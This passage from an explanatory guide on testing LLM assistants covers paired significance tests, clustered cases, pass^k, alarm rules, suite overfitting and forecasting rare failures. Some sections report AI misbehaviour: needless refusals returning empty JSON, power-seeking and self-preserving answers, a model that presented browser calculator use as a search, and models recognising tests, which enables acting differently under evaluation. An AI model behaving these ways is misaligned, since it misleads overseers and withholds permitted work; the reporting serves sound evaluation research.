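Larger studies often use an approximation instead of the exact test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which compares 19 models, calculates `(|b - c| - 1)² / (b + c)`, where `b` and `c` are the two kinds of disagreement. For the shop's eight and two, this gives 2.5, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.114. That is close to the exact figure, but the exact test is just as easy to run on a small suite.

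### Using repeated trials in a comparison

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs of results are independent, so the shop can't run each case three times and enter 150 pairs. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) has 500 pairs of runs on 100 tasks, five pairs per task. It reports the test with a warning that pairs from the same task aren't independent, and it also counts how many tasks gained or lost. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by giving each task one verdict, which is a pass only if every run succeeded. With that method, the shop would have 50 pairs, one for each case.

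Reducing three trials to one verdict discards some information. A case that goes from zero passes to two still counts as a failure under that rule. Miller's method keeps the detail:

```
for each case:
    difference = new pass rate - old pass rate

gain           = average of the differences
standard error = standard deviation of the differences / sqrt(n)
```

This method uses the usual large-sample formula, so it is less reliable when only a few cases change. For small samples with one result per case, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version of the paired comparison and provide a Python library for it.

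Repeated trials help more in a comparison than they do for a single score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of noise across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models. Pairing removes much of the noise from the choice of questions, so most of what remains usually comes from variation between answers, and extra trials do reduce that. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models that score about 50%:

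| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Separate scores, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 points |

These figures describe typical pairs of models. The benefit should be greater for two versions of the same assistant, because they are more alike. In one example, Wang compared two training runs from the same starting model on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per task, the difference was 1.7 times its standard error, too small to be significant. Averaging over five successive stages of training raised that to 3.5 times, which is strong evidence of a difference. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the pattern may not hold for criteria such as politeness.

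### Related cases count for less

The calculations so far assume that the cases are unrelated. In small suites they are often related, because the easiest way to get 50 cases is to write ten and change the names, products and prices. An assistant that misreads one of the originals will probably fail every variant of it.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much this matters using GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems. Each problem in it comes from a template whose names and numbers can change. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded how much the score of one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, varied between draws:

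| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation of the score | How often the usual 95% interval held the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

Every draw had 100 problems and the same mix of difficulty. The usual interval was about equally wide in all four designs, because its formula accounts for only the number of problems. With ten templates, the interval excluded the true score about half the time.

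Survey statisticians have long had a formula for this:

```
inflation = sqrt( 1 + (m - 1)·ρ )

m: cases per template
ρ: how alike the results from one template are
   (0: no more alike than results from different templates;
    1: identical)
```

The inflation is the ratio of the standard deviation to what it would be with the same number of unrelated cases. The part under the square root is the **design effect**. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of unrelated cases that would be equally informative.

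Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the maths templates. If the shop had 50 cases in ten groups of five and the same ρ, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.74, or 3.96, and the 50 cases would give about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. Doubling the number of variants would hardly help, since by Qiu's calculation going from five problems per template to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

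Other groupings reduce precision much less. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, and Qiu found a ρ of only about 0.04 for tasks from the same project. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects, instead of at random from the whole benchmark, made the standard deviation 1.25 times as large, so the 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones.

The simple formula underestimated the effect on the maths problems. For ten problems from each of ten templates, it predicted an inflation of 2.77, but the measured figure was 3.52. The discrepancy arose because the comparison design took each problem from a different template, which used up a large share of a small pool, such as 30 of the 40 templates at the hardest level. Two draws that each use most of the pool can't differ much, so the scores varied less than the formula assumes. When Qiu included the size of the pool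 in the calculation, the prediction rose to 3.49. On SWE-bench Verified, the simple formula overestimated the inflation, predicting 1.57 for 40 tasks from a single project when the measured figure was 1.16. This was partly because only three projects have that many tasks.

The shop doesn't need this correction, since its customers' possible requests are practically unlimited. When the templates come from a larger pool, Qiu similarly recommends widening the usual interval by the simple factor, which is about 2.8 for the maths problems. This brought the intervals for a single attempt close to 95% reliability on both benchmarks.

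Evaluators can estimate the effect from their own results. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how results within a group vary together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered errors were three times as large as the usual ones. They work less well with only a few groups. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates per draw, 53% with two software projects, and never with one, because a single project gives no information about how projects differ.

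The developers therefore need to estimate ρ from other data, such as earlier runs on a wider set of cases. Qiu suggests using at least 15 groups for this and warns that ρ depends on the model as well as the test. A simpler option is to write cases about different situations. If the shop keeps several variants of one request, it can average their results and count them as one case, which loses little information when ρ is high.

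### Passing at least once and passing every time

A pass rate of 75% can describe an assistant that handles three requests in four perfectly and always fails the fourth, or one that fails every request a quarter of the time. Two other measures help to tell them apart:

- **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of `k` trials of a case succeeds.
- **pass^k** (read as "pass hat k") is the probability that all `k` trials succeed.

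Suppose every case has a 75% chance of passing on each trial, and `k` is 3:

```
pass@3 = 1 - 0.25³ = 0.984
pass^3 =     0.75³ = 0.422
```

The assistant almost always succeeds at least once in three trials, but it succeeds all three times only 42% of the time.

The right measure depends on the product. Programmers use pass@k for code because they can test several attempts and keep one that works. The customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k because customers need reliable behaviour. The shop should use pass^k too, because it can't try several refunds on a customer and then choose the correct one. If three customers send the same request about a cracked kettle, pass^3 is the chance that all of them get the right result.

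Putting the observed pass rate into these formulas introduces a small error. *τ-bench* instead counts the possible groups of `k` trials among those that the harness ran. With `c` passes in `n` trials of a case, the estimates are:

```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
pass@k = 1 - C(n-c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, k): the number of ways to choose k items from a
```

If a case passes 15 of 20 trials, pass^3 is 455/1140, or 0.399. The simple formula, (15/20)^3, gives 0.422. It overestimates on average because it allows the same successful trial to count more than once.

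The harness should calculate the measure for each case and then average over the cases. Calculating it from the suite's average pass rate gives a different answer whenever cases differ in difficulty. For an assistant that always passes three quarters of the cases and never passes the rest, pass^3 and pass@3 are both 75%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that cubing the average can underestimate pass^3 but never overestimate it.

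A model's results can vary widely between attempts at the same task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, gave the model GLM-5.3-Flash three attempts at each of 48 tasks in one category. The model succeeded at least once on 54% of the tasks and every time on 31%, so on almost a quarter of them it passed some attempts and failed others.

The measures can also show what kind of improvement a change has made. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on about 500 simulated business tasks. Its average pass rate rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of business, but pass@5 did not differ significantly and pass@20 was almost the same. The training seems to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do, while teaching it few new ones.

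### What each suite size can detect

Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference between two versions that a paired comparison is likely to find:

```
difference = 2.80 · sqrt( (D + 2W/K) / n )

D: variance between cases of the true difference in pass rate
W: variance between trials of the same case, averaged over cases
K: trials per case, for each version
n: number of cases
```

The factor 2.80 sets two error rates. If the versions are equally good, the comparison will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. If they really differ by the stated amount, it will find the difference 80% of the time. The results, in percentage points, are:

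| Cases | 1 trial | 3 trials | 10 trials | Unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 28 | 21 | 18 |
| 50 | 26 | 17 | 14 | 11 |
| 100 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 200 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 500 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The table assumes that true pass rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes `W` 1/6, and that the two versions' rates have a correlation of 0.5, which makes `D` 1/12. (Miller's worked example uses 1/9 for `D`, apparently because of an arithmetic error, so its results are slightly larger.) It also assumes that the cases are unrelated, that the grader makes no mistakes, and that the score is meant to describe requests beyond the suite. Related cases and grading errors usually make the detectable difference larger. The figures for 20 cases are rough because the formula is designed for large samples.

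A suite that the assistant nearly always passes can detect smaller changes, because its results vary less. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. At a pass rate of 90%, with 50 cases and one trial each, the smallest detectable difference would be about 12 points instead of 26.

Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 cases for a first suite. With three trials per case, 20 cases can detect a difference of about 28 points, and 50 cases can detect a difference of about 17. Under the same assumptions, the shop would need about 610 cases to detect a difference of 5 points.

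## What does a small harness reliably catch?

A suite of 50 test cases can't reliably show a five-point fall in the average pass rate, but it can show within minutes that the invented shop's assistant has stopped issuing refunds. A small harness is dependable for failures that meet four conditions:

1. Somebody has already described the failure.
2. At least one test case triggers it.
3. It happens often enough per trial to turn up in the run.
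4. The grader recognises it.

The last three conditions fit into one formula:

```
chance of seeing the failure = 1 - (1 - f·g)^n

f: how often the failure happens in a trial that can trigger it
g: how often the grader recognises it
n: number of such trials in the run
```

Suppose a new prompt makes the shop's assistant promise an exception in 20% of its refusals, and the model judge detects 70% of those promises. One trial then reveals the fault 14% of the time, and ten trials reveal it 78% of the time. If no test case asks for a late refund, `n` is zero and the chance of catching the fault is also zero. The formula assumes that the judge's misses are random. If the judge always accepts "let me see what I can do", more trials that produce that wording won't reveal the fault.

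The description in the first condition can be broad. For example, the before-and-after check of the whole database catches changes that nobody listed individually, because its written rule is that nothing else should change.

### Failures that meet the conditions

**Broken output formats** are the easiest to catch, because code can check the format of every reply, whatever else the case tests. The developer abderrahimghazali (2026) describes a suite that caught a prompt edit that, in 12% of cases, broke JSON, a text format that other programs read. If every reply had a 12% chance of breaking, a single trial would miss the fault 88% of the time, while running 40 cases once each would miss it only 0.6% of the time.

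Switching to a new model can also break the format of replies. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 public benchmark questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell 3.9 points under a strict checker, but only 0.04 points under a looser one that ignores surface formatting. Nearly all the loss was therefore in exact formatting, which a person might overlook but which would matter to a program that parses the replies.

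**Wrong tool calls** leave evidence in the transcript or the final state. In *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, the AI data company Toloka ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on the same 711 business workflows. Among the workflows that GPT-5.5 reliably completed and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, two-thirds of the failures were extra actions or wrong written values. The shop's kettle case requires exactly one refund, so it would catch a duplicate that a check for "at least one refund" would miss.

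**Lost instructions** often result from tidying the prompt. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* gives an illustrative case in which someone at an insurer shortens a coding agent's standing instructions and drops a line against logging the contents of responses. The line looks redundant because a script already checks the logs for fields tagged as personal data. But a customer's name and phone number appear in an untagged free-text field, so the script's check passes. A separate check for logged responses fails, and the team restores the line before the change takes effect.

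Behaviour that the prompt doesn't request is more likely to get worse when the model changes. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that 5.9% of unstated requirements regressed by more than 20% across updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, almost twice the rate for stated ones. If the shop relies on the assistant answering in the customer's language without being told to, the harness needs a test case for that.

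**Needless refusals** are easy to catch if some cases require the assistant to act. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 coding prompts on seven Claude models, three to five times each. On one prompt with missing data, three of the newer models cautiously returned empty JSON, while the older Haiku 3.5 filled it in. A format check alone would pass the empty JSON because it is still valid.

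**Old bugs that return** suit a harness well, because the original incident supplies a description of the failure and an input that triggers it. But if a bug appeared in a third of trials before the fix, an assistant that still has it will pass three trials in a row about 30% of the time. Developers should measure how often the old version fails before they trust a pass from the new one.

**Higher cost and slower replies** need no new test cases, since the harness can record tokens and time for the ones it already runs. The average can hide the worst increases. On the instruction-following questions in Xu and Wu's study, median tokens per request rose 13% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, while the mean rose 36% and the 95th percentile rose 68%. Xu and Wu also cite a public statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux that, before the launch, the team had focused on average and median usage and missed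 cases where usage was much higher. Only seven or eight of the shop's 150 trials would fall in the top 5%, so comparing each case with its own earlier cost is more practical than tracking the 95th percentile.

### Running the suite on every change

Changes to the prompt, the model, the tool descriptions or the rest of the scaffold can cause these failures, so any such change is a reason to run the suite. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes this practice for a system that helps find passwords and keys left in code. The team changes one major thing at a time and compares each run with a recorded baseline. It aimed to reduce false alarms, and rejected any version that missed too many real secrets. False alarms on the test data eventually fell by 95%.

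Tursio, a company that makes a search tool for business databases, wrote its prompts for GPT-4-32k, and its test suite passed completely on that model. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same prompts had pass rates of 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models invented column names and left out sorting steps, and GPT-4.5-preview also added messages that Tursio's software couldn't read. Rewriting the prompts raised GPT-4.1's pass rate to 100%. Because every test had passed before the change, each failure identified a query that used to work, whereas a two-point fall in an average would be hard to distinguish from chance.

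A model's average score can rise even as it gets reliably worse at some questions. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, scores rose on all three of Xu and Wu's benchmarks, but on 5.0% to 8.3% of the questions in each, the pass rate fell by at least 20 points and by more than chance would explain. Xu and Wu chose these benchmarks because the models sometimes failed them, so the share should be lower in a suite of easy regression tests.

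Large suites are too slow or expensive to run in full on every change, but a subset can mislead. The monitoring company Datadog has an agent that investigates failures in computer systems. In *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, Barton describes a new reasoning strategy for the agent that looked great on a small subset of cases, until the full set revealed a regression. Datadog now runs the full set weekly, in addition to smaller, targeted tests.

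### Google's narrow tests

Mullen and Gunderman (2026), two Google engineers, argue for small, specific tests of coding agents in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*. A common mistake, they write, is to run a large benchmark, see the composite score move by a few points and have no idea why. The agent might have guessed what a vague request meant, failed to run the project's tests or invented a command option, and finding out takes a lot of work.

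A behavioural test checks one observable action. In one example, someone asks the agent about the weather in Mountain View, California, and the test passes only if the agent calls the web search tool. If it fails, the developer immediately knows that the agent answered from memory. Other tests check that the agent asks a question when a request is vague, or runs a validator after editing a build file.

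Mullen and Gunderman suggest starting with one recent mistake. Like Anthropic, they advise against requiring fixed steps when a task has several good solutions. They prefer to run tests in batches and track pass rates over time, because the result of a single run is too noisy to justify blocking a change.

The article gives no figures for regressions caught, so its advice is based on experience. The advice is sound for diagnosis, because a failed narrow test, unlike a composite score, identifies the behaviour that failed. But each test covers very little. An agent could search for the weather, misread the temperature and still pass, so Mullen and Gunderman keep the large benchmarks to check whether the agent completes whole tasks.

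In March 2026, failing behavioural tests stopped developers from merging any changes into the shared code of Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent. *ci(evals): only run evals in CI if prompts or tools changed* (gundermanc, 2026) reports that the team first lifted the block, then found and fixed a real regression behind the failures. The tests then resumed blocking merges, but only for changes to prompts and tools.

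### When should a failed case raise an alarm?

Suppose the shop has 50 regression tests, and the assistant passes each of them 99% of the time. If the developers run each case once and treat any failure as an alarm, 39% of runs will raise one when nothing has changed:

```
1 - 0.99^50 = 0.39
```

A harness that runs every night would then raise about 12 false alarms a month, and people would soon stop looking at them. The developers could rerun a failed case and raise an alarm only if it fails again, which would cut false alarms to about 0.5% of runs. However, a case whose pass rate has really fallen to 50% fails twice in a row only 25% of the time.

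More trials improve both figures:

| Alarm rule | Trials in a normal run | Runs with a false alarm | Catches a case that falls to 80% | Catches a case that falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial, any failure | 50 | 39% | 20% | 50% |
| Rerun a failed case once, both fail | About 51 | 0.5% | 4% | 25% |
| Three trials, at least two fail | 150 | 1.5% | 10% | 50% |
| Five trials, at least two fail | 250 | 4.8% | 26% | 81% |
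| Ten trials, at least three fail | 500 | 0.6% | 32% | 95% |
| Three trials, seven more after any failure, at least three of the ten fail | About 160 | 0.4% | 25% | 85% |

Every rule catches a case that now fails on every trial. The last rule is the most efficient for the shop, because it runs extra trials only on suspicious cases. All of the rules usually miss a single case whose pass rate has fallen to 80%.

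The right rule also depends on how often the suite runs. A nightly suite has a new chance to catch a lasting fault each night, so even the simple rerun rule would have an 87% chance of catching a case that fails half the time within a week. A check before a release has only one chance, so it should use more trials.

One trial per version can miss reliable regressions and flag false ones, as Xu and Wu's data show. They found 202 reliable regressions across their nine comparisons. When they picked one answer at random from each model for each question, the pair went from right to wrong on only 87 of those 202. It did the same on 88 questions that had not reliably regressed, so about half of the apparent regressions were false. Chishti and colleagues saw a database function pass every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and fail one the next day. That change could also be chance, though they suspect the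 provider silently changed something.

The calculation for the shop assumes that all 50 cases pass 99% of the time. If five of them pass only 90% of the time, the rerun rule's false alarms rise from 0.5% of runs to about 5%. Google's *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide* for Gemini CLI therefore labels each case as always passing, usually passing or usually failing, and only cases in the first group can block a change. Contributors must run a new case at least three times before submitting it, but a case with a 90% pass rate passes all three runs 73% of the time. The new case starts as usually passing and moves to the first group once nightly runs show that it is stable. A case with a 90% pass rate would pass 30 nights in a row only 4% of the time.

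Cases can also move down. NTaylorMullen moved one from "always" to "usually" because the agent's behaviour varied too much. This stopped the false alarms, but a real fault there no longer blocks a change.

Counting failures by group works better than judging each case alone when a fault weakens many related cases slightly. *CASPER* (2026) proposes an automated way to do this, following an earlier argument that single cases are too fine a unit for regression testing and the whole suite too coarse. Suppose ten of the shop's refund cases all fall from 99% to 80%, and each is tried once per run. An alarm set at two failures in the group would go off in 62% of runs, while the rerun rule would raise an alarm in only 34%. Ten healthy cases produce at least two failures in about 0.4% of runs, so five such groups would give a false alarm in about 2% of runs.

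Small declines in a single case remain expensive to detect. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that finding a ten-point drop takes about 100 trials per scenario. Testing 50 scenarios would take 5,000 runs and cost $25,000 to $75,000 for a complex agent at $5 to $15 a run. The paper proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there are too few results to decide, and a sequential test that stops as soon as the evidence is clear. In experiments on three kinds of agent task, the sequential test needed 78% fewer trials. The shop could adopt the third verdict at no cost by listing suspicious cases separately from confirmed failures.

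### Tuning to the suite

People often object that a small suite gives false confidence when nothing fails. Anthropic warns of this when the tests don't match real use. Datadog's early test environments contained little except the evidence relevant to each fault, which made the agent look better than it was in real investigations. After the team added unrelated services and background errors, the pass rate fell by about 11%.

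Teams also adjust their systems until the suite passes. Suppose the shop's developers try ten equally good prompts on 20 cases, with one trial each, and keep the one with the best score. If the cases' true pass rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, that score will be about 14 percentage points too high on average, purely through luck.

The effect can become large when automated tuning tries many revisions. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tuned scaffolds on 45 command-line tasks, chose the best version on another ten and tested it on 34 new ones. The average gain across three models was zero. In *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), the gain was smaller on new tasks than on the tuning tasks in 13 of 15 settings, less than half as large in eight, and negative in four.

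*AgentSWE* (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents. Two database agents built by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99 on the cases available during development but 11.0 and 6.5 on new ones. Development cases still helped. On a PDF translation task, having two instead of none raised the score on new cases by 34.3 points. People who make a few edits a week probably overfit more slowly than these systems, but they also select for lucky results.

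The usual remedy is to hold out some cases, as with the labels for testing a judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the software splits the suite once and reports only the overall pass rate on the held-out part. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 working cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. The paper presents this close match as evidence of real improvement, but 10.5 points is a net gain of only two cases out of 19. Even if the change fixed two cases and broke none, the evidence is weak, because when two equally good versions differ on two cases, both differences will favor the same version half the time.

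Held-out cases are therefore a weak check for a small suite. The study's other suites have four to eight of them, enough to reveal only gross failure, and the study skips them for suites of fewer than 20 cases. Larger held-out sets can reveal smaller differences. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied at 16 out of 24 on the development cases but differed by 8.34 points on 120 held-out ones. The shop could keep all 50 cases for everyday use and collect a separate held-out set from real conversations to run only before major releases.

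Held-out cases also become less useful with repeated use, because each time developers choose a version by its held-out score, they tune to those cases a little. The shop can move the used cases into the everyday suite and write replacements from recent conversations. It then has to run the old version on the new cases too, or the scores won't be comparable. Replacing cases also keeps the suite closer to what customers currently ask, though each new set is as small and noisy as the last.

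The simplest response is to claim less. Developers can truthfully say "The assistant still passes these 50 cases" however much they tuned it, and keeping those cases passing is the purpose of regression testing. To claim that "The assistant handles 98% of requests correctly", they need fresh cases that represent real requests. Tripathi and colleagues make a similar distinction. They restored their suite to 100% by rewriting the prompts, but warn that regression tests protect only the current workload. They also built a second set of 110 questions from production use.

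None of these measures helps with a failure that nobody has described. Held-out cases usually come from the same people and conversations as the rest of the suite, so they tend to share its gaps. In 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code noticed regressions that automated tests had missed.

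## Why can a suite pass while rare failures remain?

A suite can miss a regression even when every test case is sound and every verdict is right, because it tries so few of the situations that users meet. Even in the situations it does try, a run without failures leaves room for some. Suppose a failure happens in a share `f` of trials and the grader always recognises it. The chance that `n` independent trials all pass is `(1 - f)^n`. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run:

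```
(1 - f)^n = 0.05

f = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)
  ≈ 3/n     (the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3)
```

After 50 trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is 5.8%, or about one request in 17. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty runs of 50 trials would have no failures. After 300 trials with no failures, the limit is 1.0%. The Wilson interval gives a higher limit of 7.1% for 50 passes out of 50, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end.

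The limit rises to about 1.6% if one of the 300 trials fails, and to about 1.4% if none is marked as a failure but the grader is a model judge that detects only 70% of failures.

If a failure happens once in 10,000 uses, a run of 300 trials has about a 3% chance of catching it. Raising that chance to 95% requires about 30,000 trials, which would take a week if run one after another at 20 seconds each. A product with a million uses a day would produce about 100 of these failures daily. The invented shop, with perhaps 1,000 conversations a day, would have one about every ten days. That rate is tolerable if the assistant gets a delivery date wrong, but not if it gives out a stranger's address.

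### Which requests the bound covers

The calculation assumes that each trial is drawn at random from the requests the failure rate is meant to describe, which is rarely true of a small suite.

Suppose the shop's 300 trials consist of 50 test cases run six times each. The limit of 1.0% then applies to the average failure rate on those 50 messages. Repeating a message gives no information about other messages, so the limit for new requests could be as high as 5.8%, the figure for 50 trials. If the 50 cases are ten situations with five variants each, and the variants of each situation always pass or fail together, there are only ten independent cases and the limit is 26%.

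These figures assume that the developers drew the cases at random from customers' messages. They actually took them from bug reports and their own ideas, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to customers. Suppose 2% of the shop's customers ask about a gift that somebody else bought, and no test case covers gifts. The assistant could mishandle every one of those requests and still pass the suite, however many trials the developers run.

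### Three kinds of rare failure

Whether more trials would help depends on what makes the failure hard to see. Here are three invented examples from the shop:

| Failure | Example | Do more trials help? |
|---|---|---|
| A rare random output on an ordinary input | In one reply out of 10,000 to the message about the cracked kettle, the assistant issues the refund twice | Yes, including repeats of existing test cases |
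| A reliable failure on a rare input | The assistant refunds too much whenever the customer paid partly with a gift card | Only if the trials include new inputs |
| A failure nobody has defined | The assistant tells customers that the courier broke their kettle, which it can't know | No, because those trials pass |

Repeated trials can find the double refund, but 30,000 is a lot of trials to run for one fault. Making `issue_refund` reject a second refund for the same order would take less work, and it would remove the fault whether or not anyone sees it.

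One trial of the right test case is enough to reveal the gift-card fault. If one request in 10,000 involves a gift card, the developers would need about 30,000 different real requests for a 95% chance of including one by luck. Someone who knows how the shop takes payment might think of testing a gift card within a minute.

The claim about the courier might not be rare. It could appear in half of the kettle trials, and all of them would still pass because the grader checks only the refund table. More trials would produce more transcripts that contain the fault, but somebody would have to read one and recognize it.

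Many real failures fall between the double refund and the gift card. For example, an unusual phrasing might raise the chance of a bad reply from one in a million to one in fifty. Each input then has its own probability of failure, and tests can measure that probability before anything has visibly gone wrong.

### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to estimate failures that a test is too small to show. Their method has five steps:

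1. Draw a sample of queries, for instance 1,000, from the same source as the queries that the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each query's **elicitation probability**, the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. One way is to generate many replies and count. A faster way, if the behaviour is one particular reply, is to calculate that reply's probability directly from the model's token probabilities.
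3. Convert each probability `p` to a score, `-log(-log p)`, and keep the ten highest scores.
4. Plot those scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to a share of `1/n`, where `n` is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability. The result is a forecast for the riskiest of the `n` queries.

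The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three known patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, whose tail is roughly straight on such a plot.

In terms of the original probabilities, this means that `-log p` for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. With invented numbers, and only two measured points instead of ten:

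| Queries | Riskiest query fails | `-log10 p` | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 time in 1,000,000 | 6.00 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 time in 10,000 | 4.00 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 time in 460 | 2.67 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 time in 60 | 1.78 | forecast |

The values in the third column fall by a third at each step. None of the 1,000 test queries would fail noticeably, but the forecast for 100,000 queries includes one that fails in 1 of every 60 replies.

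The main experiment used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, the researchers forecast the probability for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the real probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000.

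The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The average absolute difference was below two percentage points, so in most of these misses both the forecast and the actual probability were tiny. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest ten.

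Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact reply. In a smaller test, closer to real misuse, the researchers sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of the instructions. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether more than half of the replies to the riskiest query would contain that piece.

The method also did well on a different task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions with 100,000 system prompts, and some answers were power-seeking or self-preserving. The average error for the riskiest prompt was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 when no prompt in the sample had made the model favour the bad answer, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues add that a model's choices on such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended use.

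### What the forecast assumes

The forecast assumes that the queries in the sample come from the same source as those in use. Attackers who adapt their queries to the model's replies break this assumption, as do customers who start asking for something new. The largest extrapolation in the experiments was a thousandfold, whereas a popular model receives billions of queries a day. The line also depends on only ten queries, so a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast.

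A further assumption, which matters more for the shop, is that the riskiest queries in the sample resemble the failures still to come. If a gift card always makes the assistant fail and nothing else ever does, there are no near misses to extrapolate from. The method also cannot forecast the claim about the courier until somebody has defined it as a failure.

Forecasting can also take more trials than plain testing. The sampled version of the experiment used 100 replies per query, and 500 when too few queries had shown the behaviour. For the shop, 1,000 customer messages with 100 replies each would be 100,000 trials, over three times as many as would probably show a one-in-10,000 failure directly. The forecast is worth the extra trials to a company about to serve millions of users, especially if it has access to token probabilities. Jones and colleagues also suggest saving trials by dropping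 queries once they look unlikely to be among the riskiest.

### Replaying real conversations

Another approach takes test inputs from real use and doesn't extrapolate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and the old model's last reply, and has the new model write that reply instead. Graders then count unwanted behaviours, and the company uses the counts to forecast how often the new model will show them after release. Once the model is released, the same graders run on real traffic to check the forecasts.

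The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tests this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, covering 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming each behaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. They were more useful for the 11 behaviours whose rates actually changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and were closer than that assumption for 8 of them.

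The results also give some evidence on whether past queries can represent future ones, which Jones and colleagues had to assume. Williams and colleagues separated the errors due to old conversations from those due to an imperfect copy of ChatGPT's working environment. The largest error was 21-fold, but with a perfect copy the largest would have been about 2.5-fold. One behaviour was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and occurred at a rate of 35.2. The study covered behaviours common enough to count, so it doesn't show that old conversations also represent the rarest inputs.

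Nobody had defined that behaviour, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in advance. The model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. According to OpenAI, an automated audit of the replayed conversations would have revealed it before the release of GPT-5.1, because the audit looked for new kinds of misbehaviour as well as known ones.

Replay can still miss failures that are rare relative to the sample size. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one message in 200,000, and warns that a million samples are unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in ten million conversations (the chance is about 10%).

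The shop could replay a few hundred old conversations with little extra code. It would need a copy of the database as it stood when each customer wrote, or the assistant would look up the order and find that the shop had already refunded it. Gift cards, presents and muddled messages would come up in the replays as often as they do in real conversations. A few hundred conversations would probably miss a one-in-10,000 request, but they would include most of the common situations that the developers had forgotten.

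### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. It may not, because models can often tell a test from real use.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to separate test prompts from real ones. When they applied it to four sets of prompts from deception tests, it classified 37% of the prompts in one set as test-like, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. The probe may have been responding partly to form, since the prompts it classified as tests often had more structure and formatting.

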